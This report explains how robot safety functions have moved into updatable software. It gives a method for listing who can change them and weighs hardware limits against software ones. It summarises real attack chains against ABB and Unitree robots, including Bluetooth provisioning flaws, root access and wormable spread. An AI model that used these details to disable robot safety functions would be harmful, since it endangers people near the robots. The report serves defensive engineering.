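# Protecting robot safety functions that run as updatable software

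## How robot safety came to depend on rewritable software

Robots can strike, crush or trap people near them, so engineers build in safety functions such as speed limits and emergency stops. A safety function is any function whose failure can directly raise the risk of injury. A robot's safety layer consists of all its safety functions and the hardware, code and settings that carry them out. On early industrial robots, this layer was largely fences, switches and relays, and changing it took a technician with tools. On many current robots, much of it is code and settings that a manufacturer or owner can replace remotely.

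An over-the-air update is new software sent to a robot through a network or radio link. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robot safety around a four-layer model of a modern robot. Sensors and motors are in the bottom layer, and update services are in the top layer, in the cloud, where they connect to whole fleets. Owners have good reason to want updates, since they repair faults, including dangerous ones. But an intruder who controls the update route can also use it to change a robot's software.

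### One command, from planner to motor

When a robot arm has to move a part from a conveyor to a tray, the command starts in the application computer, the general-purpose computer that runs perception, planning, networking and apps. Planning software there turns the task into a path through space. A motion controller then works out the angle and speed each joint needs, compares them with joint sensor readings, and corrects the difference many times a second. It sends its output to the drives, the power electronics that feed current to the motors. Brakes hold the joints still when the motors have no power.

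A separate safety controller runs alongside this chain and can slow or stop the robot regardless of the application computer's commands. It is built to a standard for functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping safety functions working when parts fail. It has its own inputs, such as emergency stop buttons and gate switches. It acts late in the chain, typically by cutting power to the motors, so a bad command from the planner cannot bypass it.

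*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes the parts of the controller for a caged six-axis arm from ABB. A main computer interprets the robot's program and plans its paths. An axis computer runs the control loop for the joints. A drive unit powers the motors, and a contactor unit, in effect a heavy-duty switch, connects or disconnects them. The operator carries a teach pendant, a handheld screen with a joystick, an emergency stop button and a switch that the operator must keep pressed while moving the robot by hand. Wires run from the button and the switch to a safety board, which users cannot program and which consists mostly of discrete circuits and relays.

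The main computer in the ABB robot's controller was connected to the network. At every start, the axis computer and the pendant fetched their firmware, the stored software that runs their hardware, from the main computer and accepted it without checking who had made it. Anyone who took over the main computer could therefore take over the other two. ABB patched or mitigated the flaws that the researchers reported, although some were hard to remove without breaking the start-up process.

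Some robots have no safety controller on board. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a work cell that Siemens engineers built around a Unitree G1, a two-legged humanoid. A light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guards the open side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A safety controller outside the robot evaluates the signal and sends a stop command by radio. On the robot, a computer with no safety rating receives the command and signals the walking software to make the robot stand still. The parts up to the radio link are certified, but the stop also depends on the robot's general-purpose hardware and the manufacturer's own code.

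### Why fences and relays gave way to code

A fence protects people regardless of what the robot does behind it. When someone opens the gate, a switch opens a circuit, a relay drops out and the motors lose power. This arrangement does not depend on the task and has almost nothing to adjust. However, it also keeps people out of the robot's reach, which is inconvenient when a job needs both a robot's strength and a person's hands.

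Collaborative robots, or cobots, are arms intended to work close to people without a cage, so their own motion has to be harmless. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which Feng and colleagues link to a new stage in robot safety, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate, which differs by body part. A heavier tool or a sharper workpiece also changes the speed at which a collision becomes dangerous. Another technique, speed and separation monitoring, slows the robot as a person approaches and lets it speed up again when the person leaves. A relay cannot do this, because it takes sensors, a calculation and stored limits that somebody can adjust for each job.

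Quarta and colleagues described a gradual shift, then under way, "from hardwired logic to more flexible software-based implementations". They also surveyed experts who work with robots. Only 20 of the 50 they approached answered, so the percentages are rough, but 60 per cent of respondents said they had needed to customise their robots' safety measures, and about 30 per cent found the default measures too limiting for some uses. Customers like these give manufacturers a commercial reason to make safety limits adjustable.

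The selector between manual and automatic mode is one safety function that moved from hardware to software. In manual mode an operator may stand close to the arm, because the arm moves only on the operator's command. On the caged ABB arm, the selector was a physical key switch wired to the safety board. On YuMi, ABB's cobot, it was a software panel on the pendant. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but they found evidence in its pendant software that a program could change the mode without any action by the operator. The main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, has moved in the same direction. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition replaces the older term "safety-rated soft axis and space limiting" with fuller provisions on software-based and dynamic limits.

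Software can still be a reasonable choice for safety because it can slow an arm to a harmless speed as a hand comes near, which a fence cannot do. But protection now depends on the contents of a memory chip, which can change without anyone touching the machine.

### Rated functions and best-effort functions

Two robots may both stop in front of a person, but there may be much stronger evidence that one of them will stop next time. A rated safety function has a written specification, an analysis of how its parts can fail, and a reliability grade. Many consumer and legged robots rely instead on best-effort obstacle avoidance, which may work well every day, but nobody has established how often it fails dangerously.

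Besides the light curtain in the G1 cell, Ding and colleagues gave the robot a local obstacle stop that uses LiDAR, a laser range sensor. They left the obstacle stop out of their safety case because they had not established its reliability grade, its independence from other parts, or the share of its faults that self-tests would catch.

Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has a better-documented obstacle avoidance system. According to Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*, the system uses five depth cameras, which have gaps in their view, mainly at the rear corners. It can miss moving obstacles, and the company warns that Spot may collide with people even when the system is on. By default the robot tries to stay about 7.5 centimetres away from nearby objects, and an operator can add up to 50 centimetres in the control app. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations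 Manual* (2025) states that obstacle avoidance covers only the body and legs, while the optional arm can extend about 85 centimetres beyond them. The same manual describes a software force limiter that helps the robot keep its balance, and adds that "this is not a safety function".

Clearpath Robotics, on the *Safety* page for its outdoor vehicles, guarantees no level of safety or reliability for software or for hardware without a safety rating. ISO's *Robotics*, the first part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218:2025, excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach, so it does not cover household robots.

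Manufacturers use "safety function" in the narrow, rated sense when they write such disclaimers. Under this report's broader definition, obstacle avoidance is a safety function wherever its failure would increase the risk to someone in the robot's path, whatever the manual calls it. Best-effort functions usually run on the application computer, alongside the apps and network software. An intruder who gains control of that computer can switch them off or change their settings, and a robot without rated functions may have no other protection for people nearby.

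### What a performance level measures

Rated functions usually have a performance level, which runs from a (lowest) to e (highest) in the standard ISO 13849. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of the standard's first part, bases the level on a control system's ability to perform a safety function "under foreseeable conditions". Designers first estimate the risk that the function has to reduce, which sets the level it needs. They then show that the design reaches that level, largely through the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour.

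A speed limit rated at performance level d must have a dangerous failure rate between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year would then lose its speed limit, on average, once in 250 years at the higher rate and once in 2,500 years at the lower. A fleet of 1,000 such robots runs four million hours a year, so its owner should expect between 0.4 and 4 such failures annually. Level e is ten times stricter; Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* puts its upper bound at one in ten million per hour.

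Engineers calculate the figure by adding the failure rates of the parts in the chain. Ding and colleagues reproduce a Siemens calculation for a conventional emergency stop. The button and its wiring contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller with its input and output modules 5.0, and the two contactors that cut the power 1.45. The total is a little over 7 per billion hours, well within level e. Such calculations use component lifetimes, the proportion of faults that self-tests detect, and the likelihood that one event disables two parts together. Software does not fail at a steady rate through wear, so the standard sets rules for how it is developed, reviewed and tested.

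This arithmetic does not account for attackers. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on more precise methods, calculates the failure frequency with Markov models, which represent a system as states with a rate for each transition between them. ISO's draft of that report lists constant rates among the assumptions that users must verify. A constant rate is a sensible approximation for a relay or a processor, because a part in its useful life is about as likely to fail this hour as the next. No comparable rate exists for a person who picks the moment, studies the design and tries again after a failed attempt. Attacks on separate robots are also not independent. The owner of the 1,000-robot fleet could expect faults to disable at most about four speed limits in a year, but a single altered update, if the robots accepted it, could remove all 1,000 in a night without making the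 level d rating incorrect.

DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that the standard does not cover IT security, although its drafters acknowledge that security problems can affect safety functions and refer readers to separate documents. In 2017, Quarta and colleagues had found that none of the robot safety standards they examined explicitly accounted for an attacker.

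Redundancy can reduce the chance that a safety controller fails dangerously. High-grade controllers commonly have two channels, each able to stop the machine alone. If each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of failing dangerously over some period, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is one in a million. Real channels share a power supply or a hot cabinet, so engineers allow for common causes of failure. The Siemens example uses a common-cause factor of 10 per cent in one of its two calculations. If a tenth of failures affect both channels, the chance of both failing rises to roughly one in 10,000, which is still a tenth of the chance for a single channel.

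If somebody changes a speed limit from 250 to 2,500 millimetres per second in a software image and both channels accept it, the common share is 100 per cent and the second channel adds nothing. The self-tests do not help either. Two-channel designs compare results and, on a mismatch, put the machine into its safe state, a condition chosen in advance because it harms nobody. But both channels now compute the same wrong answer, so there is no mismatch to detect. Building the channels from different hardware, a standard remedy for shared design faults, helps only if an intruder cannot supply an altered image for each.

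### Write access and physical safety

An assessor approves a particular design, which is more specific than a model of robot. DGUV explains that under the 2023 edition, the specification of each safety function must state, among other things, the event that triggers it, the reaction it must produce, the longest permitted response time and the operating modes in which it must be active. The assessor judges the design against those entries. If someone then replaces the code or changes a stored limit, the evidence no longer describes the robot. Protecting these robots therefore rests on the claim that a safety assessment holds for particular code and settings, so anyone who can change them has power over physical safety.

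The G1 cell allows a worked example. A light curtain must stand far enough away that the robot has stopped before a person who crosses the beams can reach it. The standard formula is

S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance, K the speed at which a person approaches, T the total time the system needs to stop, and C an allowance for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain responds. For a walking person K is 1,600 millimetres per second. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T at about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's own stopping movement accounts for up to 1.0. The first term is therefore 1.76 metres, before any allowance for the robot walking toward the curtain. Suppose that altered walking software takes half a second longer to halt. The person covers another 0.8 metres in that time, but the curtain still stands where the installer put it. Every certified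 component performs exactly as rated, and the person can reach a robot that is still moving.

Quarta and colleagues showed the same thing in experiments on the physical ABB arm. The controller read its joint tuning, speed limits and brake characteristics from files that an intruder could rewrite. Changing one tuning value on one joint bent a straight movement by a little under 2 millimetres, enough to ruin some workpieces. The researchers also replaced the pendant's firmware, which carried no digital signature (a value that only the holder of a private key can produce, which lets others verify who approved the data). The screen then showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. The safety board's relays and the emergency stop button still worked, but an operator who believed the screen would have had no reason to press the button before stepping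 close.

The researchers did not run the most destructive changes, which would have driven the joints past their physical limits. Instead, a technician who normally operated the robot read the altered files and confirmed what they would do. The researchers tested only one controller, and they caution that other makers' products may not contain the same bugs. The reliance on changeable files is less specific to ABB than the bugs are, because one controller model has to drive many different arms and needs stored values to describe each of them.

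The harm that write access can do depends partly on which protections remain in hardware, such as the mechanical clutches that cap the force of most of the Spot arm's joints. It also depends on the robot's safe state. A fixed arm is usually safe once its motors lose power, and the contactors that cut the power run no code. But a humanoid that loses power in mid-stride falls over, so the G1 keeps its motors on and balances. When Ding and colleagues cut its communications in 12 trials, it reached a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials are too few to show much about rare failures, and there is no figure for the dangerous failure rate of the balancing software that the G1 relies on instead of contactors.

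A safety-related stop on Boston Dynamics' Spot cuts the motors. The robot sinks to the floor with its arm limp, or may tip over if it is on stairs. Spot's manual tells operators to assume a clearance of at least 1.2 metres to the front and rear and 2 metres to the sides. This stop is clumsy, but it doesn't depend on balancing software. On the G1, by contrast, a person who can rewrite the balancing software can also decide what the robot does after it receives a stop command.

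## Finding which safety functions can be changed, and by whom

Protecting a robot requires knowing which of its safety functions other people could change, and who those people are. The usual way to find out is to make an inventory with one entry per safety function. *Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls keeping track of the automation code running in a factory "a fundamental prerequisite" for managing its vulnerabilities. Stored limits need to be tracked too, since changing a limit can be as dangerous as changing code.

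### The inventory, step by step

It is best to start from injuries, because a list that starts from files or network ports will leave out functions that nobody thinks of as software. Go through the ways in which the robot could hurt someone, and write down whatever is supposed to prevent each one: slowing down near people, staying inside a boundary, keeping hold of a load, keeping its balance. Best-effort functions belong on the list too, even if the manual denies that they are safety functions. Then record six facts about each function:

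1. The computer or circuit that carries it out.
2. The file or memory that holds its safety settings, the stored values that tell it where its limits lie.
3. Everyone who can write to the code or the settings.
4. The interface each of them would use, such as a cable, an app, Bluetooth or an over-the-air update.
5. The check that stands in the way, such as a password, a key switch or a digital signature.
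6. Whatever still protects people if the function is gone.

Finding everyone who can change a safety function takes the most work, because write access to one component can give write access to another. On the ABB controller, for example, anyone who could write to the main computer could also change the axis computer, and a list of direct connections would have missed them. A diagram helps if it has a box for each computer, including phones, technicians' laptops and the manufacturer's servers, and an arrow from each box to every box whose code or settings it can replace. Anyone who can reach a safety function by following the arrows counts as having write access to it, however many boxes lie between.

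A check protects a safety function only if an intruder lacks what the check requires. GCVE (2020), a public catalogue of software flaws, lists a programmable controller from SICK whose default credentials allowed people to disable safety features. Default credentials often appear in manuals, so the inventory should count them as no check. Another record in GCVE (2020) describes mobile robots from MiR whose programs for exchanging data and commands were reachable through every network interface, including over poorly secured wireless networks.

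Each entry should also include its source, whether a document, a test or a guess. A tester can check write access by clearing the area around the robot, logging in with the least privileged account and trying to lower a speed limit slightly through each interface in turn. A slightly lower limit should do no harm, and if the change survives a restart, that account can write to the setting. The tester can check the fallback by switching the function off in the same empty area and watching what the robot does.

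When documents and tests are not enough, somebody can take the robot apart. *Small Wonder* (Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues, 2021) reports that taking apart three popular industrial cobots helped pinpoint vulnerabilities in their internal and external networks. The inventory needs repeating after every update, because an update can add a service or an interface.

### Three functions on one robot

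Take an imaginary 100-kilogram wheeled robot that carries parts around a workshop. Its cameras slow it to 0.3 metres per second near people, and its safety controller limits it to 1.2. The motors could drive it at 2.0 if nothing held them back. It also has a red stop button, wired to the contactors that cut the motor power. Its inventory might look like this:

| | Camera-based slowing | Speed limit | Stop button |
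|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the code runs** | Application computer | Safety controller | No code, only wires and contactors |
| **Where the settings are** | A file on the application computer | The safety controller's own memory | No settings |
| **Who can write** | The manufacturer, the owner's administrators, some apps, and anyone who takes over the computer | The installer's technicians, and anyone who takes over their laptop | Nobody remotely; a person with tools can rewire it |
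| **Interface** | Over-the-air updates, Wi-Fi, the app store | The manufacturer's configuration program, through a cable | The electrical cabinet |
| **Check** | A signature on updates, but only a password for settings | A technician's password | A lock, and a monthly test of the button |
| **What is left without it** | The speed limit and the stop button | Camera-based slowing and the stop button | Camera-based slowing and the speed limit, but no way to stop the robot by hand |

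A moving robot has kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so this one carries 4.5 joules at 0.3 metres per second. Without camera-based slowing, it can reach a person at 1.2 metres per second with 72 joules, 16 times the original energy. If the speed limit is also lost, it can carry 200 joules, about 44 times the original energy. The stop button still works, but if a bystander needs one second to notice the danger and press it, the robot travels 2 metres before it begins to brake.

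The bottom row of the table assumes that only one function is lost. That is often reasonable for faults, but a single intruder may be able to change several functions. So for each writer, we cross out every function that the writer can change, directly or by following the arrows, and see what remains. If the safety controller accepts changes only through a cable that a technician plugs in, we cross out one column for an intruder on the application computer, and the worst case is 72 joules. If the controller instead shares a network with the application computer, and somebody has saved the technician's password on that computer, we cross out two columns for the same intruder, and the worst case is 200 joules.

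A stop with a red button isn't necessarily hardwired, since the button's cable may end at an ordinary input of the application computer. The stop on a wireless handset is a radio message unless the documents show otherwise.

An operator may also lose the remote stop if an attacker cuts off their access to the robot. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) describes two flaws in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without a login, steer it and send it commands, including the emergency stop. The other let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from taking back control. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, reported no fix for either flaw.

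### Collision protection as an ordinary setting

Some research and service robots have let programs turn off collision protection through an ordinary software setting. The security company IOActive found this in 2017, when it assessed more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, UBTECH and Universal Robots and identified nearly 50 vulnerabilities. There can be good reasons to turn the protection off, for instance when a researcher wants an arm to touch a table. But the setting also means that everyone who can run a program on the robot belongs in the "who can write" row, and on many robots of that time this was a large group. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a look back at the study, describes network services that required no authentication.

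In a 2026 assessment of three consumer robots, IOActive and the robot security firm Alias Robotics found problems comparable to those found in particular products in 2017. A powered exoskeleton accepted 177 Bluetooth commands without authentication from up to 70 metres away, including some that controlled its motors. On a window-cleaning robot, an intruder could switch off the suction motors while the machine was working. Suction holds the robot to the glass, so it is a safety function for anyone standing below.

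An AI agent did most of the analysis in that assessment. It started with only each product's name and access to the robot, and it found 38 vulnerabilities across the three machines. People guided it and stepped in when tests reached the manufacturers' servers. When owners list who could change a safety function, they can no longer leave someone out because robots seem too obscure for that person to attack.

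### Unitree's wireless set-up channel

The owner of a new Unitree robot uses a phone to send it the Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. In 2025 and again in 2026, researchers used this channel to gain full control of the computer that runs locomotion. An inventory could easily leave the channel out, because setting up Wi-Fi is not a safety function.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first set of flaws, known as UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. The robots encrypted their set-up messages, but the keys were built into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authenticated user. The robots also did not check whether the network name and password they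 received contained code, so an intruder could insert code that the robot would run as root, the account that may change anything on a computer.

In the inventory, the interface was Bluetooth, the check relied on a secret that had become known, and anyone within radio range could make changes. According to NVD (2025), the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected the four models because they share firmware. All Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase, MIT Cheetah, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2.

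Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped responding to them in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". But an update may not help a robot that an intruder has already reached. Makris warned that hidden software in the start-up routine could block new firmware without the owner knowing.

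Intruders could also get into these robots without using Bluetooth. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws in the Go2 that Laflamme found with another researcher. On version 1.1.7, an intruder could run code as root through the robot's internal messaging system without authentication. On version 1.1.11, an intruder could get in through the phone app's stored list of preprogrammed actions. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes another critical flaw, in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. It dates from 24 October 2026, and OffSeq knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

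In August 2026 Laflamme published an attack through the Bluetooth channel of the G1 EDU, a variant of the humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains the attack chain, catalogued as CVE-2026-76640. The robot sent its key to any nearby device without pairing. The key was encrypted and only Unitree's servers could decrypt it, but they did so for any Unitree account without checking whether the account holder owned the robot. With the key, an intruder could use the Wi-Fi set-up functions and exploit a memory error there to gain root access on the locomotion computer.

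The other flaw, CVE-2026-76639, can be exploited without Bluetooth. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the robot's chatbot service barely checked the names of files it accepted. Someone with a network connection to the robot could therefore place a file where another service would trust it and run it as root. A chatbot has no safety role, so an inventory of only safety software would have omitted it, but following the arrows would have led from the chatbot to the walking software. Laflamme's work was easier because other researchers had broken Unitree's firmware encryption years before.

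VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) both list G1 EDU firmware up to and including version 1.5.2 as affected by the Bluetooth flaw. Paganini wrote that the attack worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range, but The Hacker News noted that Unitree lists the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody had confirmed the flaws on its other robots.

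Unitree closed part of the route in July 2026 by adding the missing ownership check to its servers. An intruder now needs an account bound to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, so the check alone does not protect a robot whose key someone already has. The memory error was in the robot's firmware, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any version fixed it. Version 1.5.5.0, which Unitree released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack chain, but Modern Robotics & A.I. noted in December that Laflamme had not checked this himself. An owner should install that version or a later one and mark the entry as untested.

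Both disclosures described the attacks as wormable, meaning that one compromised robot could take over the next without anyone's help. Makris and Finisterre argued that an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range. Laflamme demonstrated the spread on two G1 robots in one room, and says that the July fix breaks that exact procedure. His test shows that the attack can spread between robots, but not how fast or how far. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that real spread depends on factors such as the distance between robots, the mix of firmware versions and how quickly the manufacturer issues patches. A warehouse with dozens of G1s would be much more exposed than a laboratory with only one, which has no other robot to infect.

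Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, suggested in 2025 that owners keep Unitree robots on isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth. This reduces the number of people who can change the robot's software, without waiting for the manufacturer to act. It may not be easy, since he added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

### What would still protect people from a compromised G1

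For the G1, the hardest entry to complete is the last one, the protection that remains. Laflamme wrote that an intruder could "disable collision detection and other safety checks" on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). He offered this as a possibility, and Paganini, who quotes him, reports no test of it. The claim is plausible for any check that runs on the locomotion computer, because an intruder with root access can replace any software there.

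The stop function is a little better documented. In the cell that Ding and colleagues described, it depended on the walking software, so someone who has replaced that software can make the robot ignore a stop command. The light curtain then gives no protection at any distance, because the stopping time T in the formula S = K × T + C no longer has an upper bound, and so neither does the safe distance S. Only protection that doesn't depend on the robot's response, such as a closed fence, still works.

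Obstacle avoidance is harder to assess. Ding and colleagues tested a LiDAR stop that they had added themselves, which reveals little about any function that Unitree supplies. In their accounts of the flaws, IEEE Spectrum, The Hacker News and Paganini don't report where the G1 keeps its obstacle-avoidance settings or whether the joint controllers enforce their own limits. They also don't mention any stop that works independently of the locomotion computer. The G1 could still have these features. An owner should look for them in Unitree's manuals, send the company any remaining questions in writing, and write "none known" in the inventory until there is an answer.

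### How common such flaws are

Unitree's long list of flaws doesn't show that its competitors do better. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable.

A wider count appeared on 2 December 2026, when the Robotic Hacking Community, a group connected with the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the main results of the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 records, 897 (79 per cent) described flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, and only 8 described flaws that required touching the hardware. The other 229 presumably require some access to the machine's software first.

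The database has 255 records of flaws specific to robots. In 167 of them, an attacker on a network could exploit the flaw without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have fixes that the group could not confirm. These figures count published flaws, so they do not show what share of robots in use could be attacked.

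The group also judged that 81 of the robot records, or 32 per cent, could have serious physical safety effects. It stresses that this is its own analysis and that the 81 are not proven attacks. This count is therefore less certain than the 897. It is fairly simple to tell whether an attacker has to touch a robot, but whether someone could get hurt depends on the robot's weight and speed, its remaining protections and the people around it.

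VicOne, a security company based in Tokyo, helped to build the database. It has close ties to the group: *robotichackingcommunity*, the group's profile on the hacking-contest site CTFtime, names the researchers behind VicOne LAB R7 as the organisers of its robot-hacking village. The Robot Report says VicOne helps robot makers and operators to identify cyber risks, so the company stands to gain if customers find the numbers alarming. VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also describes the lab as one of the bodies that assign CVE numbers, with robots in its remit. These interests are a reason to seek an independent check of the 81, though they don't make the counts wrong.

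Severity scores cannot replace such a judgement. On the common scale, CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10, the G1 EDU's Bluetooth flaw scores 7.7, in part because the attacker has to be nearby and the attack is complex. The October flaw in the Go2 scores 9.4, but the flaw with the lower score gives an intruder control of a much heavier machine, since the Go2 weighs only about 15 kilograms. In 2018, IOActive contributed to an alternative, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which considers safety and the robot's surroundings. An owner with an inventory can make a similar assessment for one robot in one room. When a new flaw appears, its record usually lists an interface or a component, and the owner can follow the arrows from there to see which safety functions an intruder could reach.

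## Choosing the limits that software cannot override

An inventory shows which safety functions an intruder could change. The designer then has to decide which limits should hold even if the intruder changes all the others. A hardwired interlock, a circuit or mechanism that prevents a dangerous state without software, can enforce some of these limits. Others require a calculation and therefore a computer, but the designer can use one that is hard for an intruder to reach. The table lists five options, from hardest to easiest to change.

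| Limit | What it costs | What it protects against | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low mass, weak motors, springy joints** | Payload, speed and precision | Any command from any software | Adapt to the task, or make a sharp tool harmless |
| **Current limit fixed in circuitry** | Strength for heavy loads | High sustained force, as when an arm pins someone | Limit speed when the arm has room to accelerate |
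| **Hardwired stop that removes motor torque** | Wiring, relays and lost working time after each stop | Any software, once something triggers the stop | Judge when to stop, or hold up a load |
| **Small separate safety controller** | Rated hardware and the engineering to go with it | A faulty or hostile application computer | Resist someone who can rewrite it |
| **Monitor on the application computer** | Little beyond development time | Mistakes by the planning software | Survive an intruder who controls that computer |

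A monitor on the application computer is still useful because it has the most complete data on the robot's surroundings and catches ordinary errors early, but it shouldn't count as protection against an intruder.

### Speed, mass and force

If a robot arm's moving parts and load act like a 10-kilogram mass at the point of contact, and software limits the arm to 0.25 metres per second, its kinetic energy, ½mv², is at most about 0.3 joules. If an intruder raises the software limit to 2 metres per second, the energy can rise to 20 joules, because eight times the speed gives 64 times the energy. But if the gearing and the motor's supply voltage keep the arm from going faster than 0.5 metres per second, the intruder can raise the energy to only 1.25 joules.

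The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 provides limits for judging these figures. For the chest, it allows a steady force of 140 newtons and a brief impact force of 280 newtons, and it models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. A spring of stiffness k under force F stores energy F²/(2k), so the brief limit corresponds to about 1.6 joules. The capped arm's energy is below that limit, while the uncapped arm's is more than twelve times the limit.

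The same calculation gives about 0.5 joules for a hand, which is stiffer. A free hand is light and moves away, so it absorbs only part of the arm's 1.25 joules. A hand resting on a table can't move away, so the cap alone doesn't protect it. These energy figures also don't cover a screwdriver or a sharp edge, which concentrates the force on a small area and has to meet a separate pressure limit.

Reducing the mass helps less than reducing the speed, since halving the mass halves the energy and halving the speed quarters it. But mass is hard to change remotely. A spring in the joint has an effect similar to reducing the mass, because it partly separates the heavy motor and gearbox from the link that hits the person. If the spring took 6 of the 10 kilograms out of the first impact, an arm moving at 2 metres per second would strike with 8 joules instead of 20. However, the spring also makes the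 arm wobble and position parts less precisely, and it can release stored energy.

Gearing that lowers the arm's top speed also multiplies the motor's force, so a speed cap does little for someone the arm presses against a wall. A circuit that cuts off excess current limits that force, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. Suppose the circuit holds the force at the tool to 100 newtons, below the steady limit for the chest. Over 20 centimetres of free space, that force can still do 20 joules of work on the arm, enough to bring 10 kilograms to 2 metres per second, so the arm needs both limits. The current limit must also leave enough force to lift the load, and a 5-kilogram part takes up about half of the 100 newtons.

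In many motor drives, the "current limit" is only a stored number, so it belongs in the inventory with the other safety settings, even if the data sheet describes it as a firm limit.

### Taking away the torque

A motor drive produces torque by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, which feeds current to the motor's windings in the right order. Safe torque off blocks those switching signals, so the motor cannot produce torque even though the drive may still have power. If the button or gate switch acts directly on the blocking circuit, no message from the application computer can restore the torque.

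A motor without power cannot brake, so a raised arm will drop unless it has mechanical brakes that close when they lose power. Standards distinguish between Stop Category 0, which removes power immediately, and Stop Category 1, which removes power after the machine has slowed down. Category 1 is gentler, but whatever controls the slowing still controls the motors until the power is removed. If that is a compromised computer and the delay is half a second, an arm moving at 2 metres per second can travel another metre. The timer that ends the delay should therefore be a hardware circuit that software cannot override.

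A hardwired stop also needs a trigger that is independent of the software, such as a light curtain, a gate switch, or an overspeed detector with its own sensor. In *The Therac-25*, a look back at a series of radiation accidents, Leveson (2017) warns that where hardware backups remain, software often controls them. Inspectors should therefore trace the wire from the stop button to the drive to check that the stop doesn't depend on software.

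### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987 among the eleven installed machines. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. For the Therac-25, AECL gave more of this work to software and chose not to copy all of the Therac-20's safety hardware.

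In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered the code for X-rays by mistake, changed it to the code for electrons and started the treatment. The software could miss a correction made during the 8 seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The machine stopped with an unexplained error message and showed a dose far below the prescription, so the operator resumed the treatment. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. Three weeks after he was treated, the same fault gave a second patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

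The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever new students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing entries. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was harmed.

This is unusually good evidence for interlocks, because the same software error occurred in machines with and without them. The cause was a bug rather than an attack, but the Therac-20's circuits blocked the beam regardless of why the software had commanded it. The circuits also hid the bug, because people treated the blown fuses as a nuisance. A robot's owner should record every trip of a hardwired limit and find out the cause, which could be an intruder if the robot is networked.

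AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. After the accidents, AECL added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, as Leveson and Turner explain. A later review found no faulty path through the code for beam scanning and energy selection. But according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the code was too complex for inspection to give high confidence in it, and AECL fitted interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

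### Letting a simple controller take over

A speed cap is the same in an empty room as in a crowded one. Limits that depend on the robot's position and motion must be calculated, and the simplex architecture is a way to keep that calculation small enough to trust. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally drives the robot. A simple controller can always bring the robot back to a safe condition, though perhaps slowly. A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and switches to the simple one when necessary.

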